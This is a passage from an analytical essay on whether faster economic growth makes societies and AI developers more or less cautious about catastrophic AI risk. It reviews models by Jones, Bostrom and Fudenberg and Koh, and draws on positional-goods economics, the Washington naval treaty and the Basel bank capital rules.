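With γ at 2, moving from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk by only about two percentage points, because wellbeing has a ceiling and 10% growth soon brings people close to it. Cutting mortality from 1% a year to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, raises the acceptable risk about sixfold.

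Jones explains that longer lives come "in the same units" as the risk of extinction. Both are measured in years of life, so falling marginal utility doesn't shrink one relative to the other. Most of the result can be calculated without considering income. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year for impatience and another 1% for mortality, which makes the life ahead worth 50 undiscounted years. Halving mortality raises that to 67. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so a 25% risk of death is just acceptable even if nobody becomes richer.

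A richer society will pay more to avoid being killed by AI, but also more to avoid dying of cancer. If AI is the quickest way to cure cancer, growing richer gives people more reason to develop it quickly as well as more reason to be cautious. This weakens the argument that wealth makes people careful.

Caring more about the future doesn't always favour caution. When Jones lowers the discount rate and leaves mortality alone, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption falls to 3.1% with γ at 2. But when AI also halves mortality, it rises to 91%. Much of that increase comes from holding the birth rate fixed, so that lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. In another example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. That is still enormous, and it depends on treating longer lives for future people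 as a reason to risk those people never existing.

### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Refusing the operation isn't safe, because about 170,000 people die every day. He considers only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Building it immediately would then give people a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If it added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

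These limits are less reckless than they sound, because "now or never" is seldom the choice. If safety research reduces the danger over time, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which research lowers it. People's yearly risk of death is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

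If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, it is worth waiting eight months to launch. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, it is worth waiting more than nine years. But if the 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch immediately, because people would die faster than the risk declined. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a finished system. He therefore favours "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it.

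The growth rate doesn't appear in this formula, so a year's wait exposes the average person to a 2.5% chance of dying whether the economy grows at 2% or 69%. Growth matters more in a later version, where Bostrom discounts the future at 3% a year and lets life after superintelligence be better as well as longer. With discounting alone, the 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of 29 years. If life afterwards would also be twice as good, launching at once is best again. Making that life a thousand times as good would add little to the urgency, since people would already care mainly about living to see it.

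Bostrom's critics object most to his leaving out future generations. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the resulting policy reckless and argues that most people would reject these gambles if asked. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledges that he considers only existing people and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy. But existing people also care about what happens after they die, and even modest concern of this kind changes the answer.

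A commenter on the LessWrong version of the paper *Optimal timing for superintelligence* tested this by supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, that sacrifice would allow a wait of almost eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The short waits therefore depend heavily on giving future generations no weight.

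Other commenters pointed out that ordinary medicine, or narrower AI built for medical research, might also help people live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that this would matter a great deal. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for safer AI and face a lower risk of death than they now face in ten years. He gives this possibility little weight in his main results, which is a serious gap in an argument that relies heavily on the deaths caused by waiting. Some commenters also feared outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI. Counting these would lower every limit, since Bostrom treats extinction as the worst possible outcome.

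The objection that 1,400 years is an arbitrary number is less damaging. The number affects the 97% limit but hardly changes the best launch date, because m₁ is already close to zero. Even if successful AI let people live for a million years, the nine-year wait would shorten by only about three months.

### Harms that leave people alive

AI could also do great damage without killing everyone, for example by crippling power grids or the financial system. Faster growth weakens the case for preventing future harms of this kind, because it raises the rate at which people should discount future dollars under the Ramsey rule (r = ρ + γg).

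Suppose an AI accident would cost $1 trillion in 20 years, with a rate of time preference (ρ) of 1% and a utility curvature (γ) of 2. If the economy grows at 2% a year, preventing the accident is worth $368 billion now. If it grows at 20%, preventing it is worth about $275 million, because the victims would be so much richer. High curvature therefore makes a growing society less willing to pay now to avoid a future loss of money, even though it makes a rich society more willing to pay to avoid extinction.

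A trillion dollars would be a trivial loss to an economy that had grown 55-fold, so it may be fairer to assume that the damage grows with the economy. If the accident would destroy 1% of output in 20 years, preventing it is worth 0.55% of today's output at 2% growth and 0.015% at 20% growth. With γ at 1, preventing it is worth 0.82% at either growth rate. These calculations assume that growth continues until the accident. If AI first caused a long slump, the accident's victims would be poorer and the discount rate should be lower.

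*Averting Catastrophes*, a 2015 article by the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, studies catastrophes that destroy a fixed share of consumption. With the usual utility function, c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), the share of consumption that people would pay to prevent such a catastrophe does not depend on how rich they are, because losing or paying a given share multiplies utility by the same factor at every income. For example, if γ is 2, a clerk and a billionaire would each pay about 1% of this year's consumption to remove a 1% chance of losing half of it.

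Extinction differs because no one is left to consume. Comparing life with death brings in the constant ū, so income no longer cancels out. If γ is 1 or more, the share of income worth paying rises as people get richer. The dollar value of a life also eventually grows at about γg, which cancels the γg in the discount rate and leaves only impatience as a reason to discount. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, a later article by Martin and Pindyck, adds deaths to their framework.

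A society growing rich through AI could therefore become much more worried about extinction but no more worried, or even less worried, about disasters that people would survive. If most of the harm AI might do is survivable, growth does little to improve safety.

### When waiting only postpones the gains

A pause can delay AI's benefits without forfeiting them. If society waits a year and then gets everything it would have had, it loses one year of the better life, however good that life is. With a total discount rate of 2% a year, as in Jones's second model, a year's delay reduces the value of the future by at most about 2%. A one-year pause that cuts the risk of extinction by more than two percentage points is therefore worthwhile at any growth rate.

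The risk reduction needed to justify a delay is usually much smaller. With γ at 2, infinite consumption would raise a year's wellbeing from 6 units to 7. Delaying AI by a year therefore loses 1 unit out of a future total of 350, so the delay is justified if it cuts the risk by 0.3 percentage points. If AI would also halve mortality, the cut has to be about 0.7 points. Jones acknowledges that delaying AI may be best while the risk can still fall, and that his calculations apply only once it can't.

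Houlden added such a pause to Jones's first model. In this version, AI brings 30% growth and a yearly extinction risk that starts at 1% and falls for as long as society waits. Houlden originally found that pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ was close to 1 or the discount rate was low. In August 2025, Houlden reported that the code had settled on pauses that were only locally optimal. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses in cases where the original found none.

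With γ at 2, a discount rate of 2% and a risk that falls by about 10% a year, solving the model directly gives a best pause of about 14 years. After the pause, society runs AI for six years at a total risk of 1.5%. Without it, society would run AI for less than two and a half years at a total risk of 2.4%, and end up much poorer. At a discount rate of 5%, the best pause is only about two and a half years. A six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk by a tenth is also worthwhile at either discount rate, although Houlden's original results suggested otherwise for γ at 2.

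These results hold only if the pause makes AI safer, which waiting alone won't do, and other dangers stay low in the meantime. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs improving AI safety against the chance that something else destroys civilisation first, and finds that it can be rational to accept an AI risk of a few per cent. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) similarly argues that delay tends to reduce total risk only if AI is dangerous compared with all other existential risks, such as engineered pandemics. If those other risks totalled 0.1% a year, they would barely affect the case for a short pause, but they would matter more over several decades.

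Society must also be able to pick up the gains later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows how a single AI company might do this. In the model, the company's computing power quadruples every year. If it would normally spend half of that power on making its models more capable, it can start a year late and follow the same path with only an eighth, using the rest for safety research. Bostrom warns that growing computing power could instead cause a sudden and dangerous leap when a pause ends. Gan's company avoids this by keeping to the original pace, which takes restraint because it could go faster.

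Gan's main scenario uses the AI Futures Project's estimate of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research is as productive as that group's judgments imply, the cheapest plan of this kind starts with seven and a half months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of AI services. If the research is only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is still 8%, and customers lose 13% of that value.

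In that second case, they also lose everything they would have received in the first two years. Over five years the company has mostly postponed its services, but an investor who looks only two years ahead would see a total loss. The plan also can't delay the company by more than its lead over rivals. Gan allows a year, based on an estimate of how long a rival would take to catch up if the leader stopped. After that, the postponed gains may go to the rival.

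## The case that people and states care about relative position

A company that waits can lose customers to a rival even while its own income grows. The loss depends on the company's position relative to its rival, so growth that lifts both does not reduce it. Economists have studied such losses mostly among consumers and workers, and international relations scholars have studied them among states.

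### Goods that growth can't multiply

Economic growth can provide more food and clothing, but however much a country produces, only a few people can hold its leading jobs or own the house with the best view. Fred Hirsch makes this argument in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his book *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He uses the term "positional economy" for goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce in this way or that crowding spoils, a definition Donald Hirsch quotes in *Some reflections on the positional economy 25 years on*. Fred Hirsch expected people to care more about such things once they had enough food, clothing and shelter, so that each further round of growth would benefit them less.

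The economist Robert Frank has developed the idea since the 1980s. *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class* (Frank 2004) defines a positional good as one whose usefulness depends on how it compares with others in the same category. People can care about such comparisons without being envious. A suit for a job interview has to look better than the other candidates' suits, so if everyone spends more, nobody's chances improve. The driver of a 2,500-pound car is about five times as likely to die in a collision if the other vehicle is one of the largest sport utility vehicles. Someone who only wants to stay alive therefore has a reason to buy a heavier car, which puts everyone else in more danger.

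Frank also cites evidence that growth doesn't make people happier. Japanese income per head rose many-fold after 1960, while average reported happiness hardly changed. But the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers later found that the Japanese surveys had changed their questions, and that people in richer countries generally report more satisfaction with their lives. So absolute income probably matters too.

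Hirsch's prediction about growth has also met objections. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, disputed the idea that growth only pushes up the price of scarce positional goods. A discussion paper from Statistics Norway, *Are there social limits to growth?*, points out that prices also affect status-seeking. If status becomes more expensive as incomes rise, people may decide it isn't worth buying, so theory alone gives no reason to expect either more or less status-seeking in richer societies.

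### Two workers and a dangerous job

*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Relative Position* (Frank and Sunstein, 2001) applies the idea to safety with an example of two workers, Smith and Jones. Each can take a safe job at $300 a week or a risky one at $350, and each values safety at $100 a week. Each also values earning more than the other at $100 a week, and finds earning less as bad as losing $100 a week.

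| | Jones takes the safe job | Jones takes the risky job |
|---|---|---|
| Smith takes the safe job | Smith $400, Jones $400 | Smith $300, Jones $450 |
| Smith takes the risky job | Smith $450, Jones $300 | Smith $350, Jones $350 |

If Jones takes the safe job, the risky job is worth $450 a week to Smith and the safe one $400. If Jones takes the risky job, those values fall to $350 and $300. Smith does better with the risky job either way, and Jones faces the same choice, so both take it. Neither gets ahead of the other, and each is $50 a week worse off than if both had chosen safety. An economist watching them would conclude that they value safety at less than $50 a week, when they actually value it at $100.

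Frank and Sunstein keep incomes fixed. Suppose instead that wages double, to $600 for the safe job and $700 for the risky one, and that γ is 2. An extra dollar then adds a quarter of the wellbeing it did before, so the wealth effect raises the value of safety from $100 a week to about $400. If being ahead brings the same wellbeing as before, its value also rises to $400. Each worker is still $100 a week better off with the risky job, whatever the other does. When both take it, they get $700 each instead of the $1,000 they would have had in the safe job, counting the value of safety. Growth has therefore raised the cost of their rivalry from $50 a week each to $300, without changing which job they choose.

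A worker takes the risky job if the extra pay plus the value of being ahead exceeds the value of safety. With γ above 1, growth makes the extra pay less important relative to the other two, so the outcome eventually depends on whether people care more about safety or rank. If being ahead had been worth $80 at the start instead of $100, both workers would choose safety after their wages had doubled twice. If they value rank at least as much as safety, they will keep taking the risky job however much their wages grow.

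### What people choose in surveys

Researchers have tried to measure how much people care about rank by asking them to choose between imaginary worlds. In a survey published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway offered students, faculty and staff at Harvard's school of public health two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first world. Harvard Magazine gives the share as 48% overall, while Frank and Sunstein give 56%.

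People seem to care less about rank when the choice concerns safety. A second survey, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (Solnick and Hemenway, 2005), found that health and safety were among the issues on which people were least likely to choose being ahead of others, according to extracts in the blog post *Mea Culpa*. *Do You Enjoy Having More than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson-Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) found that, in a random sample of Swedes, relative position mattered a lot for income and cars, but not for leisure or car safety. *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?* (2005) found a less clear pattern, in which people also cared about their relative position in holidays and insurance, and about the absolute quality of their cars and houses.

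Frank's argument depends on people comparing incomes more than they compare safety. A worker who buys extra safety loses standing by falling behind in income, but gains little standing from being safer. If people compared safety as much as income, the gain would cancel out the loss.

A much larger survey found a weaker preference for rank. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) asked 1,552 people in Germany whether they would prefer €3,000 a month while others received €2,000, or €4,000 while others received €6,000. Only 32.8% chose the lower income that put them ahead. The share choosing to be ahead was 25.3% for leisure and 16.4% for debt, and the survey had no question about safety.

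These choices are hypothetical, and people may have reasons for them unrelated to rank. Someone who feels overworked might choose a world with less work, whatever other people do. Behringer and colleagues checked for this by asking how often people compared themselves with others. For every item except debt, those who did so more often were more likely to choose being ahead, and for income the result held after controlling for work ethic, views on the environment, and satisfaction with income and leisure. They also set the amounts slightly above the German average so that the lower income wouldn't look like a loss. The original Harvard question asked people to give up half their income and the German one only a quarter, so differences between the samples must explain at least part of the gap between the results.

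People also appear to care about rank when real money is at stake. Frank and Sunstein cite a study of American women whose sisters had no job, which found that the women were 16% to 25% more likely to work outside the home if their sister's husband earned more than their own husband. But how much people care varies between countries. *Conspicuous Consumption in the United States and China* estimates that Chinese consumers care 20% more than Americans about what their peers believe about their wellbeing. Studies in poor countries have given mixed results, and some people there are apparently pleased when their neighbours do well.

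In the German survey, people satisfied with their income were somewhat more likely to choose being ahead, perhaps because those who felt poor needed the extra money. If growth makes more people satisfied, it could make them care more about rank. But the evidence is thin, since the link was statistically significant only after the researchers allowed for all the other explanations at once.

### Putting a price on it

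Frank and Sunstein concluded that governments undervalue safety because they infer its value from the choices of workers who each fear falling behind others. To correct for this, Frank and Sunstein used Dutch survey data suggesting that a family needs a 3.3% rise in income to make up for a 10% rise in everyone else's. They reasoned that a worker earning $50,000 who would pay $1,000 for a safer job if no one else did would pay about $1,333 if everyone else paid too. Based on this and other evidence, they proposed raising the official American value of a statistical life from about $4 million to between $4.7 million and $7 million.

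The $1,333 figure is too low by their own logic. If everyone gives up 3% of their income, the fall in other people's incomes offsets a third of the worker's loss, so the worker is no worse off than if they alone had lost 2%. The worker should therefore be willing to pay 3%, or $1,500.

Other economists doubt that any increase is justified. Kniesner and Viscusi (2005), in *Value of a Statistical Life*, added each worker's position in the wage distribution to the standard calculation with American data. This lowered the estimated value of a life by 25–33%, although Frank's theory had led them to expect a rise. Theirs is the only test of the theory discussed here that uses actual wages and death rates. However, a worker's rank mostly repeats the information in the wage, so including it may shrink the estimated effect of danger on pay whether or not workers care about rank.

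*Three Questions About the Economics of Relative Position*, a reply to Frank and Sunstein, objects that their numbers imply too much spite. By their estimates, a worker should be willing to spend $6,000 of a $10,000 raise to stop colleagues from getting the same raise. Some people might, but others would pay to see their colleagues do better. The reply concludes that concern about relative position could raise or lower the value of safety, depending on whom people compare themselves with and what they compare. It seems that many people care about relative income, but that nobody has reliably measured how much this lowers what they pay for safety.

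### When states compare themselves

A state has a more practical reason than a consumer to care about its position, since a stronger neighbour might attack it. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that insecure states therefore ask who will gain more from cooperation, even when all would gain something. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, turned this into a formula:

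U = V − k(W − V)

In the equation U = V − k(W − V), U is how well a state thinks it has done, V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much it cares about the gap between them. If k is 2, a deal that brings a state 10 and its partner 16 is worse than no deal. Robert Keohane and other "neoliberal" scholars believed that k was usually close to zero, and that international institutions could help states cooperate by making cheating easier to detect.

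Robert Powell (1991) largely dissolved this dispute in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. In his model, states care only about their own prosperity. They worry about a partner's larger gain only if the partner could use it to attack them, and whether it could depends on how costly war is.

In an example with invented numbers, two states each have an output of 100, and a trade deal would raise one to 110 and the other to 140. In a war, the winner takes everything that survives, and each state's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its output. After the deal, the larger state would win 62% of the time. If war destroys 5% of their combined output, attacking would bring the larger state 147 on average, compared with 140 in peace. The smaller state would be left with 91 on average, so it should refuse the deal, even though it doesn't care about rank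 for its own sake. If war destroys 10%, the larger state does better in peace, and the smaller state should accept.

Making both states 100 times as rich changes nothing in this example, as long as war still destroys the same share of output. But the growth rate matters a great deal if one state is cautious and the other isn't. Suppose two equal states grow at 2% a year and one of them pauses for six months. The other would gain from attacking only if war destroyed less than 0.5% of their combined output. If output doubles every year, the same pause makes an attack worthwhile if war destroys up to 12%.

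War between nuclear powers would destroy far more than 12%, so on Powell's argument they can tolerate each other's gains. That would change if one expected to become able to disarm the other, for instance with much better AI. Shulman's warning that fear of conquest can drive dangerous projects at any level of income is therefore strongest where a technological lead could let a state win a war with little loss.

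Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, added that relative gains matter less when there are many states of similar size. Two states that cooperate both gain relative to the others, so a state that refuses a deal because its partner would gain more can fall behind the rest. This argument does little to reduce concern about relative gains in a contest between two leading powers.

### Costs that everyone bears

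If Smith and Jones both had to take the safe job, each would gain $50 a week and neither would fall behind. In a newspaper column excerpted in NYU Stern's *In an op-ed, Research Scholar Robert Frank argues for workplace safety regulations* (2013), Frank compares workplace safety rules to helmet rules in sport. Helmet rules limit athletes' freedom, but he says the athletes wanted that limit.

Grieco's formula gives the same result for states. A state that bears a safety cost of 10 alone loses 10 and also falls 10 behind its rival, so with k at 2 the cost feels like 30. If its rival bears the same cost, it feels like 10. The state should therefore accept a cost three times as large under a common rule as it would alone. People who care intensely about rank will refuse to pay for safety on their own, however rich they become, but they should be especially willing to accept a rule that binds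 everyone. Frank and Sunstein point out that in the extreme case where only relative income matters, such a rule would make safety almost free.

A restriction that applies equally to everyone still favors a leader over a challenger that is catching up. Suppose a leader at 100 is growing by 20% a year and a challenger at 80 by 40%. The challenger will catch up in about 17 months. If both pause for six months, the challenger will need 23 months, and if a rule fixes the ratio between them, it will never catch up. At growth rates of 2% and 4%, catching up would take 11 years even without a pause, so six more months would hardly matter. Fast but uneven growth therefore makes a common rule harder to agree on, because whoever expects to rise would lose more from it.

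### Fixing the ratio of battleships

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building larger and more expensive battleships. Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 large warships that they had built, begun or planned.

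The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 came close to this. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. It banned almost all new construction of such ships for ten years and limited any built later to 35,000 tons each.

Japan's naval planners had wanted 70% of the American tonnage and got 60%. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted because the United States had a much larger economy and could have outbuilt Japan in an open race. Japan also won a ban on new American and British fortifications across much of the western Pacific. The treaty saved the United States the cost of an arms race and gave Japan a better ratio than it could have reached by building more ships.

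The battleship race stopped, and for more than a decade the five navies largely kept to their limits on these ships. The treaty also limited each cruiser, a smaller type of warship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many a navy could build. The navies promptly began building cruisers up to those limits. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to agree on a limit to their number. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, capped cruisers, destroyers and submarines for America, Britain and Japan, but France and Italy did not accept those caps.

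Some navies also cheated. Italy's Zara-class cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than 1,000 tons. Japan declared its Mogami class at 8,500 tons with six-inch guns, but the ships were much heavier. Their designers had also left room for eight-inch guns, which Japan fitted later.

The treaty broke down over rank. Many Japanese officers had always resented the 60% ratio, and they gained influence after the London treaty and the invasion of Manchuria in 1931. Japan demanded the same ceiling for every country instead of the ratios, and gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave. The United States and Britain refused because they had to defend more than one ocean, and an equal ceiling would have left them weaker than Japan in the Pacific. Each side could describe its own proposal as equal treatment. The limits expired at the end of 1936, and in 1940 the US Congress approved a 70%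 expansion of the American fleet, much as Katō had feared.

### The same capital rule for every bank

Banks fund their lending mostly with borrowed money and partly with capital, which belongs to their owners and absorbs losses before depositors or other lenders are hurt. More capital makes a bank safer, but bankers regard it as expensive. After several Latin American countries stopped repaying their debts in the 1980s, American regulators wanted banks to hold more capital. American banks protested that they would lose business to foreign rivals that held less, especially Japanese banks.

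The regulators responded by binding the rivals too. The United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard in January 1987, which put pressure on other countries whose banks wanted to operate in New York and London. In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from twelve rich countries, published a common rule. By the end of 1992, internationally active banks had to hold capital worth at least 8% of their assets, adjusted for risk.

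*Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour*, a review for the committee by Patricia Jackson and colleagues (1999), reported that the average capital ratio at large banks in these countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Investors were also demanding safer banks in those years, so the rule was not the only cause. More than 100 countries eventually adopted the rule, most of which had no say in writing it.

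The rule did less to equalise competition. Japanese banks could count 45% of unrealised gains on their shareholdings towards the less strict half of the requirement, so that half was easy to meet while the Tokyo stock market was booming. John Wagster's *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996) studied how bank shares in seven countries reacted to news of the agreement. Only the shareholders of Japanese banks gained significantly, by about 32% in total, which suggests that investors did not expect the rule to remove the Japanese advantage.

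Banks also found ways around the adjustment for risk, and as with cruisers, competition moved to whatever the rule measured badly. A $100 loan to a company required $8 of capital whether the company was sound or close to failure, so a bank could raise its returns by selling its safest loans and keeping the riskier ones. A promise to lend required no capital if it lasted less than a year, and banks began offering 364-day credit lines.

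The committee tried to fix this in 2004 with Basel II, which let the largest banks estimate risk using their own models. This gave each of them some influence over its own capital requirement. In June 2007 British regulators approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, which then announced a higher dividend because it expected to need less capital. In September its depositors queued to withdraw their money.

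After the 2008 financial crisis, the committee raised the minimum for the strictest kind of capital from 2% to 4.5% of risk-adjusted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The naval powers never strengthened their treaty in this way. Powell's model suggests a likely reason. A bank that falls behind loses profits and perhaps its independence, but its rivals can't use their gains to invade its country, so governments could safely keep negotiating. They also had supervisors with legal access to every bank's books, whereas each navy reported the tonnage of its own ships.

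Governments still watch one another before they apply the rules. In January 2025 the Bank of England postponed the last part of the post-crisis package by a year, to January 2027, because it was unclear when or in what form the United States would adopt its own version.

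## How faster growth changes a race between AI developers

An AI developer that slows down gives up profit and may lose its place to a rival, but it also lowers the chance of a disaster that would ruin them both. In formal models of this choice by economists and philosophers, growth can make profits larger or make them rise faster as AI improves. In several of the models, larger profits don't change how much danger developers accept, because they increase the gains from racing and the losses from a disaster equally. Faster-rising profits usually make developers accept more danger.

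Most of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. In the version that *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out, each developer has a score that rises with its capability and falls with the precautions it takes. The developer with the highest score wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. Each developer also has an "enmity" from 0 to 1, which measures how bad it considers a rival's victory compared with a disaster. At 1 it considers them equally bad, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins. If a developer values its own safe victory at $100 billion, a rival's at $40 billion and a disaster at nothing, its enmity is 0.6, and it stays at 0.6 if growth multiplies the value of both victories by ten. Raising every developer's capability does reduce the risk of disaster, because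 each developer then gives up a smaller proportion of its score to reach a given level of safety.

### When a developer stops

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers, each of which improves its AI at a steady pace until it stops for good. A developer's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While either developer continues, a disaster could permanently end both developers' profits. The risk of this disaster at any moment stays the same or rises as technology advances. If both stop before a disaster, the danger ends and they keep earning profits from their technology.

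One more month of progress raises all of a developer's later profits by some percentage, and it also carries some chance of wiping all of them out. If the month adds 3% to profits and carries a 2% chance of disaster, the developer should continue. If the chance is 4%, it should stop. So the developer keeps going until the proportional gain in profit no longer exceeds the hazard rate:

d(ln π)/dt ≤ λ

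Here π is the developer's profit, λ is the hazard rate, and the rival's technology stays fixed. If growth multiplies all profits by ten, ln π becomes ln 10 + ln π. The extra term is a constant, so the left-hand side doesn't change and the developer stops at the same point as before. The discount rate also cancels, because the progress and the disaster both change all later profits proportionally.

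Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster proportional gains delay the stopping point or, at best, leave it unchanged. One of their examples shows the size of the delay, if we treat the model's unit of time as a year. The prize a developer competes for grows by 30% a year as its technology improves, and the hazard rate starts at 20% a year and itself rises by 40% a year. If the leader takes a larger share of the market, pulling ahead of a level rival adds another 50 percentage points to profit growth. The table gives the longest the two developers would keep going and the chance of disaster by then. Its right-hand column repeats the calculation for a prize that grows twice as fast.

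| | Prize grows 30% a year | Prize grows 60% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Each takes half the market regardless | 1.0 years, 22% | 2.7 years, 63% |
| The leader takes a larger share | 3.5 years, 78% | 4.3 years, 89% |

Making the prize ten times as large would not change any entry in the table. Faster growth does a lot of damage even in the top row, where neither developer can take customers from the other, so rivalry is not the only reason a profit-seeking developer goes too far.

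AI revenue has recently grown so fast that a developer following this rule would accept extreme danger. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter of 2026. If all of that growth had depended on advancing its technology, a developer in its position following the rule would have stopped only if the chance of disaster that quarter was above 32%. Some of the growth would presumably have come from selling existing models anyway, so the real limit would be lower. A developer whose revenue grew by only 5% a quarter would stop at a risk of less than 5%, however large its revenue was.

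Profit levels cancel only when growth multiplies all profits by the same factor. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, better technology lowers the cost of supplying a product that both developers sell. Twice as many customers would double profits and change nothing else. But if customers become willing to pay more for each unit, the developers may stop advancing sooner. When the most that anyone will pay is five times the starting cost, they advance until they have cut that cost by as much as 44%. When it is nine times the starting cost or more, neither advances at all, because their margins are already so wide that cheaper production would add little to profits in proportion.

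Growth creates something like a wealth effect for companies when it enlarges their existing business more than it enlarges the gain from further development. This condition fits a mature industry better than AI, where developers expect each new model to open markets that the last one could not serve.

### When restraint can hold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who, instead of stopping for good, can slow down while safety research catches up and then speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, s, of the developers' top speed. The hazard rate is zero while the most advanced AI stays within what safety research can handle, and positive once it goes beyond that. The developers can race at top speed or pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety research.

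Each unit of a developer's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers it at rate β. If the two advance together, their profits grow at α − β, the common profit growth. Compared with pacing, racing adds (1 − s)(α − β) to each developer's profit growth if both race, and (1 − s)α to the racing developer's if only one does. The outcome depends on how the hazard rate compares with these two amounts.

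If the hazard rate is below the smaller amount, the developers gain too much from racing to keep up a shared slowdown. If it is above the larger amount, a developer does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Racing forever then can't be an equilibrium (a pair of strategies where neither developer gains by changing only its own). If it is between the two, racing and pacing are both equilibria, because each developer will do whichever it expects the other to do, although both would prefer that they both pace.

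The table shows how growth changes these boundaries, with the hazard rate held at 0.9 in every row. The first row uses values from one of the paper's illustrations, and the other rows vary those values.

| | α | β | s | Only racing below | Only pacing above | Outcome at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Either |
| Faster common profit growth | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Racing |
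| Fiercer rivalry, same common growth | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| Faster common growth and faster safety research | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Pacing |

Doubling all profits would again change nothing. Faster common growth makes restraint impossible, even though that growth benefits both developers. Fiercer rivalry leaves restraint possible but makes it depend more on trust. In the last row, safety research that keeps up better with AI more than offsets the faster growth, because pacing then costs less. If rapid growth also speeds up safety research, its overall effect on restraint could be positive or negative.

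These results assume that the hazard rate jumps to a fixed level once AI development gets ahead of safety research. If the hazard rate instead rises as the gap widens, faster profit growth also makes developers give more weight to the later, more dangerous part of a race. When safety research is nearly as fast as AI development, this effect can be enough to make restraint easier. Fudenberg and Koh find that more patient developers, who care more about distant profits, are also more willing to pace. But investors usually demand higher returns in a fast-growing economy, and a developer that has to satisfy them can't be as patient.

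Restraint also depends on whether developers can see each other's progress. In one version of the model, a developer's progress stays hidden until it deploys a new system. A developer that secretly races can therefore build a lead before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead. With the values in the first row of the table, pacing survives if progress stays hidden for up to 0.61 units of time. If common profit growth is 30% higher, the limit falls to 0.28. A faster-growing industry therefore needs quicker disclosure to sustain the same restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could provide this disclosure.

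*Racing to Ruin* contains a similar result. If developers learn slowly enough that a rival has stopped, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, even where prompt news would rule it out. Technology in that model advances one unit per unit of time, so doubling the speed of progress has the same effect on monitoring as doubling the delay. If AI advanced twice as fast, an inspection system that reports every three months would be only as useful as one that reports every six months at the original speed.

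Prompt news of whether a rival has stopped isn't always enough either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if a developer thinks it likely that its rival will never stop, whatever happens, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, somewhat better monitoring can make matters worse, because each developer then loses little by waiting for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

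### What a month of delay is worth

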